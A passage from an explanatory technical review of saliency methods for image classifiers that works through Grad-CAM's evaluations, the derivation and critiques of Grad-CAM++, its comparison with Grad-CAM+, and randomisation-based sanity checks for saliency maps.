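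| VGG-16 | 61.12 / 51.46 | 57.20 / 45.14 | 56.51 / 46.41 |
| GoogLeNet | 61.31 / 50.55 | 56.40 / 43.00 | 60.09 / 49.34 |
| AlexNet | 65.17 / 52.64 | 67.19 / 52.16 | 68.3 / 56.6 |

Grad-CAM's top-1 error is 4.6 points lower than that of pixel gradients on VGG-16 and 1.2 points lower on GoogLeNet, but about 3 points higher on AlexNet. Together, these results give weaker support for using the internal layer than the VGG-16 comparison alone, which is the one Selvaraju and colleagues report. On AlexNet, they compare Grad-CAM only with another method, c-MWP, which had an error of 92.6%.

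These differences also have causes other than the heatmaps. The pixel gradients went through GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background, before boxes were drawn. CAM's boxes used a threshold of 20% instead of 15%. The two teams' copies of AlexNet also had different classification errors, 42.6% and 44.2%.

Grad-CAM's narrow lead over CAM on VGG-16 comes from better classification. The original network chose the right class for 69.6% of the images, and the one altered for CAM did so for 66.6%. Among correctly classified images, the box was right for about 62% with Grad-CAM, 64% with CAM and 56% with pixel gradients. On top-5 error, where classification matters less, CAM is ahead even across all images. Grad-CAM's practical advantage over CAM is that it works on an existing network without altering it.

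Results on GoogLeNet show how much the grid's resolution affects localization. On the unaltered network, CAM has the same localization errors as Grad-CAM, 60.09% top-1 and 49.34% top-5, as the proof requires. Removing the late layers to get a finer grid lowered the top-1 error to 56.40%, although the network then classified less accurately. That 3.7-point reduction is three times the difference between Grad-CAM and pixel gradients on the same network.

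The type of pooling used in training also affects localization. Zhou and colleagues trained another GoogLeNet with global max pooling, which uses only the largest value in each map. They expected it to find one distinctive part of an object, whereas training with average pooling should produce maps that are active across the whole object, because every low value reduces the average. The max-pooling network classified about as well, but its localization error was higher, at 57.78% compared with 56.40%.

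Selvaraju and colleagues also tested the effect of changing one part of Grad-CAM at a time. They used a single crop of each image, for which ordinary Grad-CAM has a top-1 error of 59.65%.

| Change to Grad-CAM | Top-1 localization error |
|---|---|
| None | 59.65% |
| Largest derivative per map instead of the average | 59.96% |
| Absolute value of each derivative | 58.19% |
| Guided backpropagation's ReLU rule | 59.14% |
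| Deconvolution's ReLU rule | 83.95% |
| No ReLU on the final sum | 74.98% |

Taking absolute values lowers the localization error, even though it discards the difference between evidence for and against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues thought these heatmaps looked worse, and attributed the lower error to the fact that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class. A heatmap can do well on such images by marking whatever object is present, so the localization test can't establish that Grad-CAM is class-discriminative.

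Removing the final ReLU has a surprisingly large effect. A negative cell lies below 15% of the maximum whether or not a ReLU has set it to zero, so the box should hardly change. CAM has no ReLU, yet its boxes on VGG-16 are about as accurate as Grad-CAM's. The increase of 15 points may come from how the software rescaled heatmaps with negative values rather than from the negative evidence.

### Seeds for segmentation, and the pointing game

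Heatmaps can also help to train other networks. One existing method learns to outline objects from image labels alone, but needs each object's rough location, which it originally took from CAM. When Selvaraju and colleagues replaced CAM with Grad-CAM from an unaltered VGG-16, the overlap between predicted and true outlines on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs rose from 44.6% to 49.6%. In one failure, the heatmap covered two people's faces but not their clothes, perhaps because faces are the most distinctive part of a person. In another, it missed bicycles, whose frames are too thin for a 14 by 14 grid.

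Other researchers had introduced a simpler test of localization, the pointing game, together with c-MWP, a method that passes probabilities instead of gradients backward through the network. For each object in a photograph, the test takes the highest point of the heatmap and counts a hit if that point lies on the object. It doesn't penalise a method for producing a confident heatmap for an object that isn't in the photograph.

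Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules to cover this. They computed heatmaps for the network's five most likely classes, and a class was rejected if its heatmap's maximum fell below a threshold, which they chose separately for each method. Rejecting a class that was absent from the photograph also counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. They observed that c-MWP tends to highlight arbitrary regions for absent classes. Because the score counts both correct pointing and correct rejection, it isn't clear how much of Grad-CAM's ten-point lead comes from better pointing.

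### Two studies with crowd workers

The first study tested whether the visual explanations are class-discriminative. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 that contained exactly two kinds of object and made explanations for 90 combinations of photograph and class. They asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of the two classes each explanation depicted, and collected nine answers per explanation.

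Workers answered correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Selvaraju and colleagues offered them only the two classes in the photograph, so guessing would give 50%. Guided backpropagation was therefore no help, which agrees with the finding that its maps hardly depend on the class. Guided Grad-CAM helped, but workers still chose the wrong class almost four times in ten. Deconvolution, whose maps look rougher than those of guided backpropagation, scored 53.33%. Multiplying its maps by the Grad-CAM heatmap raised this to 61.23% in the conference paper and 60.37% in the later journal version.

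Multiplying by the Grad-CAM heatmap improved both of the original maps, so the improvement must come from the heatmap. This is better evidence of class discrimination than any localization score. However, the study didn't test the heatmap alone, and people might have found a clear area over one of two objects easier to read than the product.

In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from AlexNet and VGG-16 and judged which network was more reliable. VGG-16 is more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 on this dataset compared with 69.20 for AlexNet. To keep accuracy out of the comparison, Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. Workers answered on a scale from −2 to 2, where 1 means VGG-16 is slightly more reliable and 2 means it is clearly more reliable.

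The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the explanations can help people trust the better network. But guided backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, even though its maps were useless for telling classes apart in the first study. Workers may have preferred the network with the tidier pictures, which could be tidy for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A comparison of only two networks can't rule this out.

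### Agreement with occlusion

To test whether heatmaps are faithful to the network, which neither bounding boxes nor crowd workers can show, Selvaraju and colleagues compared them with occlusion maps, which Zeiler and Fergus had used earlier. They made each occlusion map by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the class score fell. This requires a separate forward pass for every patch, but it measures an actual change in the network's output. They tried six patch sizes, from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels, and found that 35 by 35 gave the best trade-off between sharpness and smoothness.

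They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the patches in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The averages over 2,510 photographs were:

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion maps |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Grad-CAM scores higher than guided backpropagation, and Selvaraju and colleagues call it more faithful to the model. That is fair as a relative claim, but 0.254 is a weak correlation. Grad-CAM's ranking of the parts of an image only loosely matches their ranking by how much covering each one lowers the score. This may be partly because the occlusion maps are unreliable, since photographs with a blank square in them are unlike the training data. The comparison leaves out plain pixel gradients, so it doesn't test the choice of layer. CAM's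 lower value is also hard to interpret, because CAM requires the altered network, and its heatmaps would match Grad-CAM's if both used that network.

### Captions and questions

Step 1 works with any differentiable number that the network computes from the image. Selvaraju and colleagues used the log probability of a caption to explain an image-captioning network. In one photograph, the heatmap covered a pizza and a man but not the woman next to him, whom the caption didn't mention.

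To measure this, they used a second system that draws boxes in a photograph and writes a caption for each. They gave these captions to the first network, which had no information about the boxes, and calculated the ratio of the heatmap's average value inside the right box to its average value outside. A uniform heatmap would give a ratio of 1. Grad-CAM reached 3.27, guided backpropagation 2.32 and Guided Grad-CAM 6.38. Single words were harder to locate, and for 1,000 photographs, the highest point of a word's heatmap lay on the matching object only 30.0% of the time.

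For a network that answers questions about images, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.60, compared with 0.42 for guided backpropagation. Its correlation with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions was 0.136, over 1,374 pairs of questions and images. The network may use different evidence than people do, so a faithful heatmap needn't resemble human attention, and the low correlation doesn't show a flaw in Grad-CAM.

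### Doctors and nurses

One experiment shows a practical use for heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the same search, but its accuracy was 82% on a test set with equal proportions of men and women in both jobs.

The heatmaps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. It had learned this from the search results, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%, and the new heatmaps covered white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

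The heatmaps suggested a hypothesis here, and other evidence confirmed it. Counting the men and women in the training images would have exposed the imbalance without any heatmap. The higher accuracy shows that the imbalance did harm, but not that every heatmap was faithful. A heatmap over a face doesn't show whether the network used the person's gender, age or expression. The pattern of errors and the composition of the training set were needed to determine that.

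### A clear heatmap for a class the network rejects

Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, too slightly for a person to notice, to make VGG-16 classify it as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.4 to about 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" from 0.2 to less than 10⁻¹⁶. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still covered the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is fairly robust to adversarial noise, meaning alterations designed to fool a network.

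Much of this robustness arises because the heatmap depends on the derivatives of the class score, not on the score itself. If the last layer in the numerical example had a bias of −100, the score would be −92 instead of 8, but the heatmap would still be [0, 0; 0.5, 1.5]. The softmax also contributes, because it can give a class a tiny probability even when the score for that class hasn't fallen. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ for "boxer" only means that the score for "airliner" is about 46 higher. The network's late layers may well have kept a good representation of the dog while the alteration added strong evidence for something else.

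On that reading the "boxer" heatmap is correct, because it shows which parts of the image raise the network's score for "boxer". But it doesn't show whether they raise it enough for the network to predict that class. The heatmap for "airliner", the class the network did predict, highlights the background. Someone who judged the three classes by their heatmaps alone would pick the boxer or the cat over the airliner.

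The maximum value of a heatmap contains some information about whether the class is present, and the modified pointing game used it to reject absent classes. The usual rescaling for display discards this information, so a user has to read the predicted probability alongside the heatmap.

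## Grad-CAM++ and images with several objects, 2017 to 2022

Grad-CAM++ changes only Grad-CAM's rule for the channel weights, which averages the derivatives over each feature map. Its developers had two complaints about that rule. When a photograph contains several objects of the same class, Grad-CAM tends to fade those that occupy few cells of a feature map. When a photograph contains a single object, the heatmap often covers only part of the object.

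### Three objects of different sizes

The developers illustrate the problem with three feature maps of 80 cells each. Each map responds to one object, and the objects cover 15, 4 and 2 cells. The activations are 1 in the cells that an object covers and 0 elsewhere, and the derivatives of the class score are assumed to follow the same pattern. Averaging the derivatives gives channel weights of

15/80, 4/80 and 2/80

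In the heatmap, a cell on the largest object therefore has 7.5 times the value of a cell on the smallest, even though both cells have an activation of 1 and a derivative of 1 and so contribute equally to the score. The difference comes entirely from dividing every sum by 80, the total number of cells, regardless of how many the object covers.

A weighted sum of the derivatives removes the difference in warmth between the three objects. If each derivative equal to 1 is multiplied by 1 divided by the sum of the derivatives in its map, the channel weights become 15 · 1/15, 4 · 1/4 and 2 · 1/2, which all equal 1.

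The illustration assumes that the derivative is zero wherever the object is absent. In the architecture that CAM requires, the derivative is the same in every cell of a map, so Grad-CAM gives a small object and a large one the same channel weight if the last layer weights their maps equally. The fading is a problem for networks such as VGG-16, where the derivatives vary within a map.

### A coefficient for each cell

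Real derivatives are not all 0 or 1, so the developers needed a general rule for the coefficients. Write qᵏ(i, j) for the coefficient of the cell in row i and column j of map k. The channel weight in Grad-CAM++ is

αₖ = Σᵢⱼ qᵏ(i, j) · max(∂Y/∂Aᵏ(i, j), 0)

Y is a score for the class, defined later in the derivation. The max keeps only positive gradients, where a higher activation would raise the score.

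To find the coefficients, the developers require that the channel weights, multiplied by the totals of their feature maps, add up to the score:

Y = Σₖ αₖSₖ, where Sₖ is the sum of all the activations in map k

They insert the formula for αₖ without the max, and differentiate both sides twice with respect to a single activation. Let q be that activation's coefficient, S the sum of its map, and Y′, Y″ and Y‴ the first, second and third derivatives of Y with respect to it. The first differentiation gives

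Y′ = (sum of all coefficients times derivatives in the map) + S · q · Y″

and the second gives

Y″ = 2q · Y″ + S · q · Y‴

Solving for q yields

q = Y″ / (2Y″ + S · Y‴)

This formula is no use if Y is the ordinary class score y. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so the second and third derivatives of y are zero and q is 0/0. The developers therefore take Y to be the exponential of the class score, exp(y), on the grounds that any smooth increasing function of the score would serve. If g is the derivative of y with respect to the activation, then

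Y″ = exp(y) · g² and Y‴ = exp(y) · g³

The exponentials cancel, and the coefficient becomes

q = g² / (2g² + S · g³)

Although the formula includes second and third powers, it needs only the internal gradient g, which one backward pass computes. Where g is zero, the software sets q to zero.

### Large gradients saturate

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by g² gives q = 1/(2 + Sg). A positive gradient g therefore adds

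g / (2 + Sg)

to the channel weight. There is also a factor of exp(y), but it is the same for every map and disappears when the software rescales the heatmap.

When Sg is much smaller than 2, the cell adds about g/2 to the channel weight. As g grows, the amount levels off at 1/S. In a map whose activations add up to 4, a gradient of 1 adds 0.167, a gradient of 3 adds 0.214, and no gradient can add more than 0.25. A few very large gradients therefore can't dominate a channel weight as they can in a plain average. The limit is also lower for maps with more total activation, which reduces the influence of objects that cover a large area.

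Both feature maps in the numerical example have a sum of 4.

| Feature map | Positive gradients | Amounts added | Grad-CAM++ weight | Grad-CAM weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 2/10 | 0.2 | −1 |
| A2 | 1 and 3 | 1/6 + 3/14 | 0.381 | 0.5 |

The weighted sum 0.2·A1 + 0.381·A2 is the heatmap

[0.8, 0; 0.381, 1.143]

The true contributions are [8, 0; 3, −3], and Grad-CAM gave [0, 0; 0.5, 1.5]. Grad-CAM++ gives the top left cell, which Grad-CAM set to 0, 70% of the maximum value. But the maximum is still at the bottom right, where the activation lowers the score.

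A2 also gets 0.167 of its 0.381 weight from the gradient of 1 in its top left cell, even though that cell contributes nothing to the score because its activation is zero. This extra weight makes A2's other cells warmer. The coefficient q depends on the sum of the map but not on the activation in its own cell, so it doesn't reflect whether the pattern is present there.

For the three objects in the illustration, the final formula gives channel weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The smallest object's weight is now 57% of the largest one's, up from 13%. This is a clear improvement, but it falls short of the equality that motivated the method.

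The effect also depends on how large the gradients are. If the derivatives were 0.01 instead of 1, the weights would be about 0.070, 0.020 and 0.010, a ratio of 7 to 1 between the largest and smallest, which is almost as unequal as Grad-CAM's 7.5 to 1. Grad-CAM++ evens out differences in footprint only if Sg is not small compared with the 2 in the denominator.

### What is wrong with the derivation

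As Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) note in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, the derivation starts by assuming that the score is a linear function of the feature maps. The second and third derivatives of a linear function are zero, so the formula for q would again be 0/0. Taking the exponential of the score makes these derivatives nonzero, but an exponential isn't linear, so this step contradicts the starting assumption.

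Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found several further problems. One is that the derivation treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. They compare this to solving αx = x² for α by differentiating both sides with α held fixed, which gives α = 2x instead of the correct α = x.

The derivation also drops the cross derivatives, which describe how the derivative with respect to one activation changes when another activation changes. For an exponential, the cross derivative for two activations with gradients g and h is exp(y) · g · h. In the numerical example, the top left cell of A1 has a gradient of 2 and the bottom left cell of A2 has a gradient of 3. Their cross derivative is 6·exp(y), larger than the second derivative of 4·exp(y) that the derivation keeps for the A1 cell. Lerma and Lucas work out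 the corrected first step, which contains an extra sum over all the feature maps and can't be solved for a single coefficient.

More careful differentiation would not give a unique set of coefficients, because there is only one equation per class but a separate unknown coefficient for every activation in the target layer. Infinitely many sets satisfy the equation, but the one Grad-CAM++ uses generally doesn't. In the example, the channel weights times the map totals add up to 0.2 · 4 + 0.381 · 4 = 2.32, in units of exp(y), when they should add up to 1.

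Lerma and Lucas also show that adding any linear function of the activations to Y changes the equation but not the coefficients, because differentiating twice removes linear terms. The same coefficients can't solve both the original equation and the changed one.

The choice of exponential matters more for the heatmap. If any smooth increasing function of the score is allowed, then exp(λy) is as good as exp(y) for any positive number λ, and the coefficient becomes

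q = 1 / (2 + λSg)

With the three objects, a λ close to zero gives Grad-CAM's ratio of 7.5 to 1, and a very large λ makes the three weights nearly equal. So λ controls how strongly the method evens out footprints, and the derivation doesn't justify setting it to 1. The softmax exponentiates the class score in just this way, which could justify that value, but the derivation doesn't use the softmax.

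The mathematics therefore does not support the formula, though the formula may still make good heatmaps. Grad-CAM++ has to be judged as a rule of thumb, by its results.

### Average drop, increase in confidence and win rate

The Grad-CAM++ paper introduced three measures that later work adopted widely. All three use an explanation map, made by rescaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and multiplying the photograph by it pixel by pixel. Warm regions stay visible and cold ones turn dark. The network classifies both the full photograph and the explanation map. Let Yᵢ be its confidence in the class for the i-th full photograph, and Oᵢ its confidence in the same class for the corresponding explanation map.

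- Average drop is the mean of max(0, Yᵢ − Oᵢ)/Yᵢ over all photographs, as a percentage. Lower is better.
- Increase in confidence is the percentage of photographs for which Oᵢ is higher than Yᵢ. Higher is better.
- Win rate is the percentage of photographs for which one method's explanation map causes a smaller drop than the other's.

Suppose the confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.6 for one photograph and rises from 0.5 to 0.7 for another. The first drop is 25% and the second counts as zero, so the average drop is 12.5%. The increase in confidence is 50%, because the confidence rose for one of the two photographs.

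| Network and photographs | Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Average drop | 46.56% | 36.84% |
| VGG-16, PASCAL VOC 2007 | Average drop | 28.54% | 19.53% |
| VGG-16, PASCAL VOC 2007 | Increase in confidence | 21.43% | 18.96% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Average drop | 30.36% | 28.90% |

On ImageNet with VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ also beat Grad-CAM on 70.72% of the images. On both datasets, the network's confidence fell considerably less when it was given only the regions Grad-CAM++ highlighted than when it was given only those Grad-CAM highlighted.

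Grad-CAM does better than Grad-CAM++ on one measure. On PASCAL VOC, its explanation maps raise the network's confidence more often, even though their average drop is higher. This may be because the photographs often contain objects of several classes. A narrow heatmap can raise the confidence by hiding a competing object, but it lowers the confidence more when it cuts off part of the right object.

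The ResNet-50 result is the most informative, because the advantage in average drop shrinks from 9.7 points to 1.5. ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, has the architecture that CAM requires. If the target layer is the last one before the pooling, every derivative in a map is w/Z, the map's weight for the class divided by its number of cells. Adding up the Z equal amounts gives a Grad-CAM++ channel weight of

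αₖ = w / (2 + wF) if w is positive, and 0 otherwise

where F is the mean of the map and wF is its contribution to the score. With some 2,000 maps sharing the score, most contributions are small compared with 2, and the weight is then roughly w/2. Apart from the missing negative weights, that is the same as Grad-CAM up to a constant. A small gap is what one would expect of a network in which derivatives don't vary within a map and footprints cause no fading. It also means that the gains on VGG-16 don't carry over to every architecture.

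### Coverage of the object, and viewers' trust

Grad-CAM++ heatmaps usually cover more of the object than Grad-CAM heatmaps do, and the localization results reflect this. The developers kept the pixels above a set fraction of the heatmap's maximum and measured how well this region overlapped the object's box in photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They divided the area shared by the region and the box by the total area the two cover together.

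| Threshold | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

With no threshold, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ localize objects almost equally well. Grad-CAM++ does better as the threshold rises because it spreads high values more evenly over the object, while Grad-CAM's values fall off quickly around a peak, leaving little of the object above half the maximum. This supports the complaint that Grad-CAM covers only part of an object, but it doesn't show which method is more faithful to the classifier.

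In a study of trust, 13 people saw pairs of explanation maps for 250 ImageNet photographs from five classes and chose the map that gave them more trust in the model, or answered that the two were about the same. They chose Grad-CAM++ in 44% of their answers, Grad-CAM in 22%, and neither in 34%. Both maps in a pair explained the same prediction, so nothing about the network could justify trusting it more in one case than in the other. The study therefore measured which maps people found more convincing, and people may be more easily convinced by a map that shows a whole dog than by one that shows half of it.

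Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues (2019) combined Grad-CAM++ with SmoothGrad in *Smooth Grad-CAM++*. They averaged the first, second and third derivatives over several noisy copies of the image before calculating the weights. They judged the heatmaps to be sharper and better localized, based on a few example images and no quantitative test.

### Do larger heatmaps simply win?

A heatmap that covers more of the photograph hides less of it, and one at its maximum everywhere would have an average drop of zero. The developers anticipated the objection that Grad-CAM++ does well only because its heatmaps are larger, so they cut off both methods' heatmaps at a series of quantiles to compare the methods with the same share of pixels kept. They report that, at every quantile, the regions from Grad-CAM++ preserved at least as much of the network's confidence as those from Grad-CAM.

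Fu and colleagues, who developed XGrad-CAM, also fixed the area in their test. They blended the 20% of each image's pixels with the highest heatmap values towards the average colour, so in this test a better heatmap should cause a larger fall in confidence. On VGG-16 and the ImageNet validation photographs, confidence fell by 49.4% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.9% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ competed with their own method, so they had no incentive to favour it.

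The test only partly removes the advantage of broad heatmaps. Fu and colleagues blended each pixel in proportion to its heatmap value, so a heatmap that stays close to its maximum across the 20% hides more than one with a narrow peak. Even so, the two results together make it unlikely that area alone explains the lower average drop. The lead of 2.5 points is much smaller than the 9.7 points the developers reported, although the measures are too different for a direct comparison.

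### Two classes in one photograph

Grad-CAM++ was meant for photographs with several objects of one class. It has a serious weakness when the objects belong to different classes, because it uses only positive gradients.

If the activations come after a ReLU, they can't be negative, so the coefficient q is positive wherever g is positive, and every channel weight in Grad-CAM++ is zero or positive. In Grad-CAM, a feature map that mostly counts against the class gets a negative weight and lowers the heatmap where it is active. In Grad-CAM++, even a feature map with negative gradients in 195 cells and a positive gradient in only one raises the heatmap wherever it is active.

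To see the effect on class discrimination in the numerical example, suppose the network has a second class whose derivatives are exactly the opposite of the first class's. Its score is then −8, and anything that supports one class counts against the other.

| Heatmap | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| True contributions | [8, 0; 3, −3] | [−8, 0; −3, 3] |
| Grad-CAM | [0, 0; 0.5, 1.5] | [4, 0; 0, 0] |
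| Grad-CAM++ | [0.8, 0; 0.381, 1.143] | [2.4, 0; 0.333, 1] |

Grad-CAM gets most of the signs wrong here, but its two heatmaps don't overlap. Grad-CAM++ highlights the same three cells for both classes, because each feature map has some positive gradients for each class. The cells' relative intensities differ between the two heatmaps, but someone looking at either one would conclude that all three cells support that heatmap's class.

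Fu and colleagues found the same effect in people's answers. They adapted VGG-16 to PASCAL VOC 2007, chose 100 photographs with objects of exactly two classes, and made a heatmap for each class. As in the Grad-CAM study with crowd workers, they multiplied the heatmaps by guided backpropagation. Five people then said which class each picture highlighted. They could also answer "both" or "none", which always counted as wrong. They answered correctly about 71% of the time with Grad-CAM and 31% with Grad-CAM++. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and in the example pictures Grad-CAM++ also highlights objects of the other class.

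The ImageNet tests can't detect this problem, because most photographs in them contain objects of only one class. Selvaraju and colleagues encountered the same limitation when they tried using absolute derivatives in Grad-CAM, a change that also stops negative derivatives from cancelling positive ones.

The weakness should be milder in networks that end in global average pooling. In these networks, all the gradients in a map have the same sign, so a map that counts against the class has no positive gradients and gets a weight of zero. It therefore adds nothing to the heatmap, though it also can't offset what other maps add.

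### Grad-CAM with positive gradients

If the coefficients have no sound derivation, the better results on VGG-16 might come from the other change, the removal of negative gradients. Lerma and Lucas tested this by comparing Grad-CAM++ with a simpler method, which they call Grad-CAM+. It is ordinary Grad-CAM with negative derivatives set to zero before the averaging:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ max(∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j), 0)

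They first looked at the coefficients. If Sg is small compared with 2, q = 1/(2 + Sg) is close to ½ in every cell. The channel weight is then about half the sum of the positive gradients, which differs from the Grad-CAM+ weight only by a constant factor. For a sample image in VGG-16, most values of Sg lay between −0.2 and 0.15, and most coefficients between about 0.48 and 0.53. They found the same clustering around ½ over 10,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes.

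These measurements undercut the original argument for the method. At an Sg of 0.15, saturation reduces a cell's contribution to the channel weight by only 7%, far too little to even out footprints of 15, 4 and 2 cells. In VGG-16, then, the part of the formula meant to keep small objects visible has little effect.

A few coefficients were extreme, with values across the whole collection ranging from about −1.4 million to 560,000, and Lerma and Lucas call the computation numerically unstable. Coefficients become extreme when Sg is close to −2, which brings the denominator close to zero. But if the activations come after a ReLU, S can't be negative, so Sg is negative only where the gradient is. Grad-CAM++ sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying them by the coefficients, so the extreme coefficients normally have no effect on the heatmap.

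The Grad-CAM++ paper also reports a test of the method with negative gradients included, which did significantly worse. Lerma and Lucas take this as a sign that positive gradients matter most. However, including negative gradients also brings in the unstable coefficients, which can turn evidence against a class into support for it. In the numerical example, each gradient of −2 in A1 would add −2/(2 − 8), or +0.33, to the channel weight. The poor result may therefore come from the formula breaking down for negative gradients rather than from the negative gradients themselves.

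The direct comparison with Grad-CAM+ avoids this difficulty. Lerma and Lucas used the 4,219 ImageNetV2 photographs for which VGG-16 gave the right class a probability above 0.5. For each photograph, they made explanation maps with two methods, ran both through the network and divided the first method's resulting probability by the second's. They took the geometric mean of these ratios, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. A value of 1.24 means the probability was typically 24% higher with the first method's heatmap.

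| Comparison | Gradients of the class score | Gradients of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

With gradients of the probability, Grad-CAM+ achieves over 90% of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the two methods perform almost identically. With gradients of the class score, which Grad-CAM++ was designed for, Grad-CAM+ achieves about 70%. The remaining 6% advantage of Grad-CAM++ is small, but with more than 4,000 photographs it is unlikely to be chance. The methods also differ more on single photographs than on average. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio was 0.41, a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. "Practically equivalent" therefore describes the average result fairly but is somewhat too strong for an individual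 heatmap.

The probability gives the closer match, likely because changing an activation hardly alters it when the network is already confident. The gradients are then tiny, so Sg is close to zero and the coefficients are even closer to ½.

Grad-CAM+ gives the numerical example channel weights of 0.5 and 1, and a heatmap of [2, 0; 1, 3]. Rescaled to a maximum of 1, the two heatmaps are

Grad-CAM+: [0.67, 0; 0.33, 1]

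Grad-CAM++: [0.70, 0; 0.33, 1]

They are indistinguishable by eye. This agreement is partly luck, because the coefficients for the positive gradients in the example are between 0.07 and 0.17, which is not close to ½.

The comparison covers one network and one collection of photographs, and its measure shares the weaknesses of average drop. These limits matter less for showing that two methods are alike than for showing that one is better, although two different heatmaps can get the same score by chance. Lerma and Lucas also found software that discards negative gradients but labels the method plain "Grad-CAM", so a published comparison between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ may compare two nearly identical methods.

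## Tests of pixel gradients against internal gradients, 2018 to 2023

Grad-CAM had mixed results against plain pixel gradients in localization tests, and Selvaraju and colleagues left pixel gradients out of their occlusion test. From 2018, other researchers tested gradient methods in ways that don't depend on how convincing a heatmap looks. Most tested only pixel gradients, so their results apply to Grad-CAM only where the same reasoning holds at an internal layer.

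### Randomising weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) required a heatmap to change when the network loses what it has learned. In cascading randomisation, they replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below it, and so on down to the first, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. After each step, they compared the new heatmap with the original for the same image. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others as trained.

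They measured similarity in several ways, including rank correlation, both with signs and with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average value and the pattern of two maps in small windows, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. To calibrate these measures, they compared pixel-gradient maps for 50 images with pure noise, and every measure was close to zero.

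A separate test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network can't have learned any real connection between images and classes, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. The test covered only small networks for classifying handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. For an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. The maps from plain pixel gradients and Grad-CAM did change, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing.

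In the gradient-times-input maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible through several steps of randomization. The rank correlation of absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline comes from the photograph, so a viewer could easily mistake a map from a random network for a real explanation.

These failures are evidence against guided backpropagation's altered ReLU rule, which according to Nie and colleagues largely reconstructs the image. Guided Grad-CAM fails because it multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation map. Internal gradients and plain pixel gradients both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer internal gradients. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is useful, since a method that used the network's weights to generate meaningless noise would pass too. Adebayo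 and colleagues present the test as a check to run before using a method, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### The role of the task

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images alone could make a method fail a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. Their heatmaps would then look alike even if the method reflected each network perfectly. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object.

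They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they placed two small ImageNet images side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the image from one group of five classes. A residual network trained on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 77%. Its guided backpropagation and plain pixel gradient maps covered only the espresso, while those of a random network covered both images.

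The evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the network. This is compatible with its maps hardly differing between two classes, because training can teach the lower layers to suppress baboons, which would remove the baboon from the map for every class. Yona and Greenfeld didn't test Grad-CAM. Their argument makes the failures less damning and gives less reason to trust the test to separate good methods from bad ones.

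### A similarity measure that favours noise

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that guided backpropagation does badly in randomisation tests but well in occlusion tests. Using 1,000 ImageNet images and several networks, they replaced the 30 patches that each method ranked highest in an image with blurred copies. The networks' confidence fell substantially faster with guided backpropagation's ranking than with rankings from plain pixel gradients or gradient times input. A map of outlines may do well in this test simply because the outlines in most ImageNet photographs belong to the right object.

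Part of the discrepancy comes from SSIM. For two maps A and B, it multiplies two fractions in each window:

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

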